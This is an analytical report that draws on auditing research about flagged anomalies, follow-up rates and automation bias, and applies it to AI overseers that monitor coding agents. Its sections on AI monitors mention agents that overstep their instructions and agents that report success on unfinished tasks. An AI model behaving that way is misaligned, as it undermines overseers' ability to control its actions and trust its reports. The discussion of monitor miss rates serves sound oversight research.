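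Legitimate and illegitimate changes to the flagging rules can have the same visible effect. For example, adding gift cards to the expected patterns shortens the list of flagged items, and so does raising a cash threshold from €1,500 to €5,000 because the team is busy. An inspector could not tell from the lists alone which change was justified, so the auditor would have to record the reason for each.

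Some machine-learning tools can also learn from the auditor's decisions. On the public ledger, Gronewald and colleagues simulated an auditor who reviewed 25 entries at a time and marked the anomalies. After each round, the researchers retrained the model and ranked the remaining entries again. The number of anomalies found in 100 reviews rose from an average of 40 to 68, but the number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. The model had mostly learned to find more of what the auditor had already confirmed. This result comes from three runs on one synthetic ledger, but it gives auditors a reason to be careful when precision improves after retuning, because the tool can still miss the same kinds of error as before.

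### Testing a sample of the exceptions

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) rejects the same three reasons for changing the settings. According to its *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology*, from February 2023, an auditor with a long list of exceptions may instead test a sample of them, if the sample gives a reasonable basis for conclusions about all of them.

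The sample has to be representative, which is easier when the exceptions resemble each other. If they differ, the auditor can sort them into more uniform groups, for example by value or date, and sample each group. The auditor can instead test every exception or use a different procedure on the whole population.

An auditor looking for fraud would probably prefer to read the highest-scoring flags first, but one who needed a conclusion about the whole list would need a representative sample. In the million-entry example, a random sample of 200 flags would include only about two bad entries. From that sample, the auditor could estimate that roughly 1 per cent of all 10,089 flags were bad, although with a wide margin of error. Reading the top 200 might turn up 40 bad entries, but the auditor could not assume the same rate among the other 9,889 flags.

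The rules are looser when an auditor uses a tool only to assess risk. In that case, the IAASB accepts that the auditor may not need to investigate every unusual item, because the purpose is to learn where the accounts may be wrong rather than to find each misstatement.

In August 2023 the Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents auditors of listed US companies, sought similar reassurance from the PCAOB. It asked the PCAOB to confirm that auditors could sample flagged items with similar characteristics, which it said could give them more confidence in testing whole populations. It also asked the PCAOB to confirm that a well-designed test of every item needed no follow-up testing if it produced no flags. The IAASB is more cautious: it does not ask auditors to investigate unflagged items individually but, like the FRC, still expects evidence about them from elsewhere.

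### Why review capacity should affect AI thresholds

The audit record predicts that AI overseers' thresholds will depend on review capacity as well as risk. Auditors told the FRC that they struggled with the number of outliers, and both the FRC and the IAASB warned against changing settings to save work. Neither gives figures on how often auditors do this, so the prediction rests more on the pressure they face than on measurements of what they do.

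AI developers face the same pressure without an equivalent professional rule. If the prediction is right, we would expect them to consider the work of human checking when they choose a threshold, and to tolerate more false positives where nobody has to read the flags. If they set the threshold by risk alone, it would depend on how much harm a missed case could do, and hiring more reviewers would not change it.

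### False positive rates of AI overseers

Published error rates show how strong the pressure can be. *StepShield* (2026), a study of ways to detect agents that go beyond their instructions, tested overseers on agent runs, 8.1 per cent of which were bad. An AI judge caught 95.4 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the good ones, so about 40 per cent of its alerts were false. A simpler tool that searched for fixed patterns caught 86 per cent of the bad runs but wrongly flagged 78 per cent of the good ones, so about 91 per cent of its alerts were false.

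The judge's precision would be much lower if bad runs were as rare in real use as people hope. With one bad run in 1,000, the formula gives a precision of about 1.7 per cent. If the judge wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of ten million agent records over five months, people would receive 560,000 false alerts, or more than 3,700 a day. OpenAI's internal monitor, which read at least that many records in five months, sent people about 1,000 alerts, or roughly seven a day.

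Even if all 1,000 of those alerts had been false, the monitor's false positive rate at the point where people became involved would have been at most about 0.01 per cent. A small team can read that many alerts, as the prediction would suggest. But the alerts alone are not enough to tell why OpenAI set the threshold where it did, since there may also have been few serious cases to report.

Overseers that approve or block an agent's actions as it works have lower false positive rates than the StepShield judge. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, decides whether a coding agent may act outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that it approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of actions that OpenAI staff had approved themselves. Its false positive rate was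 therefore 0.9 per cent if the staff were always right, and probably lower if they had approved some dangerous actions. In a separate test, it blocked 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of agents going too far.

The blog gu-log (2026) summarised results that Anthropic published in March 2026 for its equivalent system. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage had a false positive rate of 8.5 per cent and the full system had a rate of 0.4 per cent. If nearly all the actions were harmless, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850 of them and the full system about 40. Even at the lower rate, if one action in 1,000 were bad and the system caught every one, about four in five blocks would be of harmless actions.

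The next overseer looks instead for agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared a small statistical classifier with AI judges on the tau2-bench benchmark. Each flagged the 10 per cent of runs it scored as most suspicious. The classifier caught 72 per cent of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The strongest judge caught 13 per cent, little better than the 10 per cent or so that flagging runs at random would catch.

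The table applies the precision formula to four of these overseers, assuming that one case in 1,000 is bad. The false positive rate for the false-success classifier follows from its published precision and detection rate.

| Overseer | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge in *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Pattern matcher in *StepShield* | 86% | 78% | 0.1% |
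| Classifier in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | 72% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 90.3% | 0.9% | 9% |

These overseers looked for different problems in different data, so the table cannot show which is best. Auto-review's two rates also come from separate sets of cases. But the table does show that an overseer can detect about 90 per cent of problems even when almost everything it flags is a false positive.

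### How developers choose thresholds

The clearest evidence on how a developer chose a threshold comes from OpenAI's automated code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers accepted missing some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people tend to bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36 per cent of the changes that OpenAI's cloud coding agent had written entirely by itself.

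They aimed for comments that were worth a person's time. The value of a comment is the chance that it is correct multiplied by the cost it would save, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the damage from a false alarm. Rearranging this gives a threshold. If V is the cost of checking, F the damage from a false alarm and C the cost saved by a correct comment, the reviewer should comment only when the chance of being correct is greater than

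(V + F) / (C + F)

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes ten, and a false alarm does another five minutes' worth of damage. The reviewer should then comment if it is more than 23 per cent sure. If checking took 20 minutes, the threshold would rise to 38 per cent, even though the bug would be just as harmful. The time people need to check comments therefore affects which problems they hear about. Users can also instruct the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems or as many as possible, so a team with more time can choose a longer list.

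OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. The automatic checks used in training are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for them to be over-sensitive. No developer has to read each of those flags. We would expect this pattern if review capacity affects thresholds, but the two settings also differ in other ways. For example, the training checks can use extra information about the task, so they rely less on guesses about what a developer intended. False alarms can also do harm in training, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may become too cautious.

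Auto-review replaced a system in which people had to approve each action outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under the old system. Auto-review approved 713 of these and blocked seven. After four of the blocks, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three cases needed a person. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the frequent interruptions had led some users to turn off the restrictions or create very broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that began with "python".

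Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar attempt to balance fewer interruptions against the risk of harmful actions. Its classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in a test with planted cases. If it blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic based some decisions on risk alone. For instance, the classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party, however often this interrupts the work.

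Developers can sometimes avoid part of this trade-off by giving the overseer better information. When OpenAI let its code reviewer read the whole codebase and run code, instead of showing it only the proposed change, the reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. When Anthropic gave its classifier more context about the systems it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public, the classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These changes resemble adding gift cards to an auditor's expectations, because they give the tool better information about what is normal.

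Researchers have also begun to account for reviewers' limits when they compare thresholds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) used an AI model and a set of rules to score the risk of 125 agent actions, then varied the score at which an action went to a person. The simulated reviewer was reliable up to a fixed number of reviews and less reliable after that. Under this assumption, lowering the threshold can eventually make oversight worse, because the extra flags make every later review less reliable. Because the reviewer was simulated, the study can show how capacity might change the best threshold but not how quickly real people tire.

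The false-success study based its threshold more directly on the amount of review, because flagging the top 10 per cent of runs fixes the workload in advance. If the number of false successes doubled, the list of flagged runs would stay the same length and probably miss more of them. The autoencoder that flagged 1 per cent of a ledger had the same weakness.

A method from Overman and Bayati sets the threshold by the rate of bad outcomes that people are willing to accept, which does not fit the prediction. Several overseers score how far each of an agent's possible actions departs from a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The method adds up each action's scores, multiplies the total by a number, λ, and subtracts this penalty from the action's usefulness. It then picks the action with the highest result. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

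After each action, the method changes λ by η × (loss − α), where α is the acceptable rate of bad outcomes and η controls the size of the adjustment. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a safe one. With α at 5 per cent and η at 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a safe one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe outcomes cancel out one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays at or below the target if enough caution would prevent the harm. On two benchmarks, the actual rates closely matched the targets.

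This calculation does not include reviewers' time, so developers can set a threshold by risk alone, at least in experiments. But the method needs feedback on whether each action turned out badly. A benchmark can supply this automatically, while in ordinary use a person may have to work it out, so review capacity could limit how much feedback the method receives.

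## How often flagged items are followed up

A flag is useful only if someone investigates it. The follow-up rate is the share of flags that are investigated, or the share of people shown a flag who investigate further, and it can be low even when the tool works well. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025) describes research by Emily Blum and Richard Hatfield that distinguishes recognising a risk from acting on it. An auditor may notice an odd figure and still not investigate it, because checking takes time, can annoy the client and usually turns up nothing.

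### One red flag and 173 auditors

*Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether auditors are less likely to pursue a warning sign when somebody else built the test that revealed it. The participants were 173 auditors from four firms in the Netherlands, with an average of four and a half years' experience. Most had done the kind of task in the experiment before.

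The auditors had to judge whether the recorded sales of a fictional sporting goods division were reasonable. They estimated what sales should have been, compared this with the recorded figure and decided whether to do more testing. Sales had grown in line with the budget, the industry and related accounts, but the division's non-financial measures, such as customer and employee numbers, had fallen sharply. This mismatch, shown in one of five charts, was a red flag because earlier research had found it at companies that committed fraud.

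Li and colleagues randomly assigned the auditors to groups. One group of 35 helped develop the charts. They wrote down what data they would use, read that they had spent 20 hours on the work, and drew one chart themselves, which did not contain the red flag. Another 34 inherited the charts from "Sam", a fictional colleague. Another 70 inherited the charts with a memo from Sam listing the data sources and the hours spent. Some of these 70 also had to imagine being Sam, but this made no difference, so the researchers treated all 70 as one group. The last 34 received the same figures without charts.

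All three groups with charts saw the same five charts, including the group that had helped develop them. Everyone also read that the work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was close, which gave them reasons to avoid further testing.

| Group | Auditors | Wanted more testing | Would pursue or report the red flag | Named the red flag when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
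| Helped develop the charts | 35 | 54% | 37% | 31% |
| Inherited the charts | 34 | 26% | 21% | 29% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 70 | 34% | 47% | 46% |

Auditors who had helped to develop the charts were about twice as likely to want more testing as those who had inherited them. This 28-percentage-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the groups were small, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 50 points. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

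The "pursue or report" column shows the share of auditors who said they would test the red flag, ask the client's managers about it or tell their own manager. The memo raised this share from 21 to 47 per cent. The share who wanted more testing rose from 26 to 34 per cent, but that could easily be chance.

NC State's press release, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, describes the 54 per cent as auditors who said more work was needed and also went to their boss or to the company's management. The 2023 draft measures these separately, and only 37 per cent of that group would have pursued or reported the red flag. The press release also presents the rise to 34 per cent with the memo as a clear improvement, although the stronger evidence for the memo is in the other measure.

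In the same release, Joseph Brazel says that almost 75 per cent of the auditors with an inherited test "didn't even look" into the red flag. Many may have missed it rather than ignored it, since only ten of the 34 named the red flag when the researchers later asked whether anything in the data had looked inconsistent.

The 54 per cent figure has the opposite problem. Of the 35 auditors who helped to develop the charts, 19 wanted more testing but only 11 named the red flag afterwards, so at least eight wanted more testing without naming the problem that was supposed to prompt it. Some may have forgotten it by then, and others may simply have been cautious.

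The three rates therefore combine noticing a problem with acting on it, so they are not quite the chance that someone who recognises a problem will pursue it. A tool that lists suspicious entries helps the auditor notice them, and an AI overseer's alert does the same for whoever receives it. We might expect higher follow-up rates in those cases, at least while the lists are short.

### Why building the test might matter

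Li and colleagues attribute their result to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is yours. People can develop this feeling by controlling a thing, getting to know it closely or putting effort into it. An auditor who feels ownership of a test may also feel responsible for dealing with the items it flags.

Auditors who had helped develop the charts rated their sense of ownership at 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 3.6 for those who had inherited them. A statistical analysis suggested that this difference partly explained why one group wanted more testing than the other. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to groups but could only measure how much ownership each person felt. People who feel more ownership may differ in other ways, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the groups behaved differently.

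Ownership explains the memo's effect less well. In the draft, the memo did not raise average ownership, and it increased pursuing or reporting only among auditors with above-average empathy scores. The share rose from 11 to 55 per cent in that subgroup, compared with 33 to 38 per cent among the less empathetic auditors. This comparison splits a group of only 34 auditors in two, so it needs repeating. The abstract of the journal version, *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2026), attributes both effects to ownership, which is a stronger conclusion than the draft's results support.

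The memo may have worked in a simpler way, by telling auditors what the test compared, which could plausibly help them see when the comparison fails. It listed non-financial measures among the data, and 46 per cent of the auditors who read it went on to name the red flag, compared with 29 per cent of those who inherited the charts without it. That difference could also be due to chance.

Greater trust in the charts does not seem to explain the results, because auditors in the different groups were about equally confident that the charts were reliable.

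Of the auditors without charts, 53 per cent would have pursued or reported the red flag, compared with 21 per cent of those who had simply inherited charts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many wanted more testing. The auditors without charts also spent nearly 13 minutes on the information, compared with about nine for those who had helped to develop the charts, and opened the raw data more often. Inherited charts may save time partly because people look less closely at the information.

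The case was hypothetical, so nobody had to do the extra testing, explain an overspent budget to a real manager or question a client they would see again next year. People may therefore have been more willing to ask for more work than they would be on a real audit. But drawing one chart in five or ten minutes takes much less work than building a test, so people who build real tests may feel more ownership than these auditors did.

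The experiment also contained a single, serious red flag, whereas real auditors often receive long lists of flagged items, most of them harmless.

### When most flags are false

Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, varied an analytic tool's false positive rate and measured how practising auditors responded to its red flags. Auditors were less skeptical when the rate was higher. Consistently rewarding skepticism helped overall, but it made no difference at the higher rate, when an investigation was less likely to find a misstatement.

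Some of this caution is reasonable, since a flag from a tool that is usually wrong is weaker evidence than a flag from one that is usually right. But auditors also have a personal reason to ignore such flags. Suppose an auditor gains G from an investigation that finds a misstatement and loses L from one that finds nothing. If q is the tool's precision, the investigation is worthwhile for the auditor personally when

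q × G > (1 − q) × L

or, rearranged, when G is more than (1 − q) / q times as large as L. At a precision of 50 per cent, the gain only has to exceed the loss. At 9 per cent it has to be about ten times as large, and at 0.9 per cent, the precision in the earlier example of a million-entry ledger, about 110 times. This leaves out the penalty for missing a real fraud, which can be severe but may come years later or never.

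Auditors do seem to lose out when they investigate and find nothing. In an early draft of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (published in 2022), Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer use the term "costly skepticism" for an investigation that was appropriate and cost money when there was no misstatement. They cite earlier experiments in which supervisors discouraged such investigations even while accepting that they were appropriate. Supervisors did not reward them even when the auditor had asked for approval first.

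Budgets help explain why. Supervisors can easily see whether an auditor kept to the planned hours, but find it much harder to judge whether an investigation was sensible given what the auditor knew at the time. Most investigations also find nothing, because material misstatements are rare. In the experiment by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 26 per cent of the auditors had never found a material misstatement.

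A firm might try to solve this by praising auditors for careful work that finds nothing. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this approach on 112 audit seniors, who read that they were new to a client and had already done some costly skeptical work on the audit. In the scenario, half had received a good evaluation for that work and half a middling one. All then examined sales figures containing a minor, moderate or severe red flag.

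The good evaluation could backfire by making auditors less skeptical on the next task, because they treated it as luck that was unlikely to happen again. The researchers compare this to deciding to "quit while you're ahead". Auditors with the good evaluation were no more skeptical of severe red flags than of minor ones, although they recognised that the severe ones contradicted the client's figures. They were also less willing to tell their manager about a severe red flag.

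The problem seems to be that auditors don't find a single reward credible. Auditors with a history of such rewards in their careers were more motivated to be skeptical. NC State's *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (2021) describes a further test in which half the participants learned that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. That half identified and investigated more red flags.

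Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer surveyed 127 audit supervisors and found that supervisors gave better evaluations for costly skepticism when they expected their own superiors to reward them for it. According to NC State, supervisors were also more likely to reward skepticism if they could suspend judgment or had been rewarded for skepticism themselves.

These experiments suggest that firms need to change both the tool and the incentives. Consistent support can partly protect auditors who investigate a flag and find nothing, but it cannot make the flags more informative. That may be why rewards failed when the tool raised more false alarms.

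### The duty to investigate

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer compare their results with 2012 inspection findings from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Its inspectors found that some auditors were aware of contradictory evidence but did not properly consider it.

The PCAOB's 2024 amendments to AS 2301, its standard on how auditors respond to risks, are more specific about items that a tool picks out. If auditors set criteria to identify items for further investigation during substantive testing, they should now consider what those items mean for the audit. An item may be a misstatement, point to a weak control, reveal a new risk, or contradict the evidence behind the original risk assessment. Auditors can ask the company's managers for an explanation, but they need evidence to judge whether it is right.

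This rule should make it harder for an auditor to run a test, print a list of exceptions and put it in the file unread. It would help less in a case like the Dutch experiment, where many auditors apparently never noticed the red flag, because an auditor has to spot an item, such as a line on a chart, before investigating it. The rule is too new for inspections to show whether it has changed what auditors do.

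Lawsuits may give auditors another reason to follow up. *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko, 2022) reviews several experiments with mock jurors. In one, jurors found it easier to imagine how auditors could have avoided a failure when the auditors' tool had flagged the misstated transactions. In another, jurors judged auditors more negligent when AI had chosen which exceptions to follow up than when a person had.

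An auditor who expects this reaction could investigate more flags, but could also choose settings that produce fewer flags, which would leave less evidence in the file of a missed warning. This is another reason the FRC's objection to changing settings merely to reduce the workload matters.

### From experiments to real audits

None of these experiments measures what share of flags auditors investigate on real audits. The Norwegian researchers, for example, counted the steps at which teams used analytics, not the share of flags they investigated. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko discuss 36 research articles on auditors' use of technology and still ask whether auditors try to evaluate all the anomalies from a full-population test or only a sample. They conclude that researchers had not sufficiently examined how analytic tools affect auditors' judgment.

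The answer matters because, as they point out, a full-population test can flag many times as many transactions as a traditional audit sample contains. A sample might contain 25, and an auditor can examine each one. One of the juror experiments they describe used a fictional test that marked 5 per cent of revenue transactions as exceptions, which would be 5,000 items for a company with 100,000 sales.

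The follow-up rate on real audits could be higher than in the Dutch experiment, because managers and partners review the work and may catch flags that an auditor overlooked. But it could also be lower, since real auditors receive more false alarms and have to do any extra work they request. A useful field study would record each flag, whether anyone opened it, what they did about it and whether the flagged item turned out to be wrong.

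Such a study would also have to distinguish investigating a flag from following it up only as a formality. An auditor who asks a manager about an unusual payment and accepts the first answer has formally followed up the flag, but may have learned very little.

### How follow-up limits overall detection

Follow-up rates matter because a problem has to pass through several stages before anyone finds it. The tool must flag the problem, a person must follow up the flag, and the investigation must reach the right conclusion. Let s be the tool's detection rate, as in the precision formula, f the chance that someone follows up a correct flag, and c the chance that the investigation then gets the right answer. Then

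overall detection = s × f × c

Suppose the tool flags 90 per cent of problems and investigators reach the right conclusion 80 per cent of the time. The table combines these assumed values with the rates at which the Dutch auditors wanted more testing.

| Group in the Dutch experiment | Follow-up rate (f) | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|
| Helped develop the charts | 54% | 39% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 34% | 24% |
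| Inherited the charts | 26% | 19% |

These results are illustrative. Only the follow-up rate, f, comes from an experiment, and it partly reflects whether people noticed the red flag at all. But the calculation shows that a better tool achieves little when few people act on what it flags. At a follow-up rate of 26 per cent, a perfect tool would raise overall detection only from 19 to 21 per cent. Keeping the imperfect tool and raising the follow-up rate to 54 per cent would double overall detection.

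The terms can also affect each other. An auditor might lower the tool's threshold so that it flags 95 per cent of problems instead of 90. This would normally produce more false positives, and Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found that auditors become less skeptical when false positives are more frequent. If the follow-up rate started at 54 per cent, a fall to about 51 per cent would cancel the gain.

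Limited time can have a much larger effect. If the team with the million-entry ledger checked a random 200 of its 10,089 flags, f would be about 2 per cent and overall detection about 1.4 per cent. Raising the threshold so that the tool flagged only the 200 highest-scoring entries would lower s to 40 per cent, but the team could then check every flag, and overall detection would rise to 32 per cent.

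The formula assumes one flag per problem, but a fraud that continues all year may trigger several. If an auditor had an independent 26 per cent chance of following up each of three flags, the chance of following up at least one would be about 59 per cent. The actual chance would probably be lower, because an auditor who dismisses the first flag as harmless is likely to dismiss similar ones for the same reason.

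A team could also have a respectable average follow-up rate while neglecting severe flags that look expensive to investigate. Ideally, people would follow up the most serious flags most often, and the average would understate how often they followed up the cases that matter, but the auditors whom Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer rewarded did not follow this pattern.

### How developers check the work of AI agents

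If the same causes operate in AI oversight, people are likely to follow up on flags less often when they did not help build the overseer or when most of its flags are false. With a company-wide monitor, almost everyone outside the team that built it is using a test they inherited.

Some of the evidence on false alarms already fits this pattern, such as the OpenAI users who turned off restrictions to avoid frequent requests for approval. OpenAI's internal monitor sent few enough alerts for people to read, but we can't tell from the number of alerts how many were investigated, or how thoroughly.

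More detail is available about how people check agents' work when no overseer has flagged a problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The interviews covered what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work.

Before the work began, developers restricted what the agent could do, discussed plans with it and divided large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and those who did usually only glanced at it. Some relied on rough warning signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers could manage with so little monitoring because they had given the agents small, quick tasks. It would be riskier on longer tasks,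 where it is easy to miss a subtle mistake at a glance.

Developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and found it difficult partly because they had not written the code. One described their understanding of it as "very surface level" and had spent a long time on a change as small as adjusting a font size. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting.

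This resembles the Dutch result, but the cause may be different. The auditors who had inherited a test were less likely to ask for more work. The developers had inherited the work itself, which made it harder to understand. A developer could review every change an agent makes and still miss a mistake, so the problem affects c as well as f. In the illustrative calculation, a follow-up rate of 54 per cent gives an overall detection rate of 39 per cent. If c fell from 80 to 50 per cent with no change in the follow-up rate, overall detection would fall to 24 per cent, the same as in the group with the memo.

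The amount of code also makes follow-up harder. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a mistake, the agent may also change other parts of the program, so the developer has to review the code again. An auditor who corrects one invoice does not normally have to worry that the others have changed.

Developers therefore took shortcuts. Some assumed that an agent had followed its plan, so they judged its work by whether the plan looked sensible. Others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Auditors under budget pressure do something similar when they don't follow up a red flag, although a developer who relies on a test has at least checked part of the result.

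Some developers did the opposite of what the ownership explanation would suggest. One sometimes checked agents' code more strictly than a person's, and another said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." The second developer's software was part of a larger system, and colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Developers were much more relaxed about prototypes, and one was happy to let the agent "run wild" when the design did not matter.

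The developers in these interviews gave reasons for checking more or less, but the interviews didn't measure how often they followed up. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all of them were describing their own habits. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they may not reflect how people oversee newer agents on longer tasks. A company could get better evidence from its own records of how many alerts people opened, how long they spent on each and what they decided.

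The developer who read every line had not written the code, but would have to answer questions about it in meetings. Ownership in the Dutch experiment also partly meant responsibility, and a company can assign responsibility to people who did not build the overseer. For example, it could make a named person responsible for each serious alert and give that person enough time to investigate. The auditing experiments suggest that this would work only if managers also accepted that most investigations will find nothing.

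## Trusting the tool too much or too little

Auditors also have to decide how much to trust a tool's output, and trusting it too much or too little can leave a misstatement in the accounts. Auditors with automation bias accept a clean result without enough checking, while those with algorithm aversion discount a warning from a tool that they would have taken more seriously from a person.

### Why people trust clean results

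An auditor has a reason to look again at entries the tool flags, but not at those it leaves unflagged. In the earlier example of a million-entry ledger, the tool left 989,911 entries unflagged, and ten of them were bad. That is about one in 99,000, so an auditor could check thousands of unflagged entries without finding a bad one. Trusting them would therefore seem to work almost every time, even though they include every problem the tool missed.

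How much a clean result is worth depends on the test behind it. Let p now be the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement, with s and a again the test's detection rate and false positive rate. After a clean result, the chance that a misstatement remains is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose the chance of a misstatement, p, is 5 per cent and the test's false-alarm rate, a, is 10 per cent. The auditor sees the same clean result, "no significant difference", whether the test is good or poor at detecting misstatements. That result lowers the chance of a misstatement to 0.6 per cent if the test detects 90 per cent of them, but only to 3.9 per cent if it detects 30 per cent.

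Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, had audit seniors estimate a client's interest revenue using a crude calculation based on highly aggregated data. The client's own figure was materially wrong. Auditors whose estimate did not differ significantly from that figure rated the calculation as stronger evidence than auditors whose estimate did, although its quality was the same for both groups.

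All the auditors then did a more detailed calculation that revealed the misstatement. Those who had seen a clean result lowered their rating of the crude test to about the level the other group had given it from the start. They apparently knew how to recognise a weak test, but did not use that knowledge while the result was reassuring.

No AI was involved, so people can trust a clean result too much even when they have done the calculation themselves. Auditors also have a motive to trust a clean result, because it can mean that an area needs no more work. When Glover and colleagues asked 68 other auditors whether they would rather find a significant difference or none, 56 preferred none.

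### When a tool has tested everything

Full-population testing can make a clean result even more persuasive. Li warns in *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors’ data analytics journey* that a large dataset may create the illusion that nothing is missing. Her review cites psychological research in which extra information increased people's confidence more than their accuracy. An overconfident auditor may stop looking for evidence outside the dataset.

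Li later ran an experiment that compared full-population testing with sampling. In her doctoral thesis, *The human factor in the audit technology transformation* (2025), she reports that auditors who evaluated evidence from full-population tests were prone to attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, an auditor who should be asking whether the evidence shows that sales are genuine might instead ask how much of the ledger the tool covered. A full-population test covers 100 per cent of the ledger even if it cannot tell a genuine sale from an invented one.

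### Evidence of overreliance on machines

To isolate automation bias, an experiment has to keep the work the same and change only who appears to have done it. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, did this and found that auditors were less skeptical of work attributed to an automated tool than of the same work attributed to a member of the audit team. He also tested whether they would be less vigilant on the next task, and found no evidence that they were.

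A tool's reputation can also affect auditors' judgment. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors evaluated a fair value, an estimate of what an asset is worth. The researchers told some of them that the engagement partner considered previous audits too skeptical. These auditors gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner's preference when the researchers described their analytics tool as more sophisticated than others on the market, but not when they described the same tool as less sophisticated.

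Some of the clearest evidence on generative AI comes from consulting. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested management consultants on a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. Current models would probably solve that problem, but people could still rely on wrong answers to harder ones.

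*How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, proposes two experiments in which auditors either complete a task on loan losses themselves or prompt generative AI to do it. Holmstrom and Peters expect the AI group to feel less motivated and to show worse judgment on a later task. This would differ from Peters's earlier result, in which the effect did not carry over.

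ISA 220 (Revised), an IAASB standard on managing the quality of an audit, lists automation bias among the unconscious biases that can weaken professional skepticism. It describes the bias as favouring a system's output even when human reasoning or contradictory information casts doubt on it. Naming the bias may help auditors watch for it, but when a tool finds no problems, they often have no contradictory information to notice.

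### When the machine contradicts the client

The best-known evidence of auditors trusting a tool too little comes from *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022). Auditors in the study proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the contrary evidence came from an AI system instead of a human specialist, particularly when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

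An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. In it, 170 audit seniors from the four largest firms, with about four years' experience on average, examined a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover. The allowance depended on the value of the property securing the loans. The audit firm had used three property price indices to update those values, while the bank had used only the two most aggressive. The audit firm's figures implied that the bank had potentially overstated its earnings by $28 million.

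The researchers told some auditors that the firm's figures came from its own valuation specialists and others that they came from its AI system, "Amadeus". The figures, the method and the description of their reliability were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied how structured the bank's process was. In the more structured version, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly, while in the less structured one, loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgment and a variety of methods. The bank arrived at the same property values in both versions.

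The table shows the average correction that each group proposed.

| Bank's process | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| More structured | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Less structured | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's process was more structured, auditors given evidence from AI proposed a correction 43 per cent smaller than those given evidence from people. The source of the evidence made no statistically significant difference when the process was less structured.

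The auditors did not seem to think their firm distrusted the AI, since both groups agreed about equally that the firm considered their source credible. With either source, they also rated the bank's evidence more highly when its process was structured. But a higher opinion of the bank's evidence led to smaller corrections only when the opposing evidence came from the AI. The auditors may have found the AI easier to overrule when the bank's argument looked respectable.

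The difference between the two rows is less certain than the gap within the first row. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 auditors for incorrectly answering questions about the case details. With everyone included, the difference between the rows was no longer statistically significant. Only 4 per cent of the auditors had used AI on an audit, so people who work with it every day might react differently.

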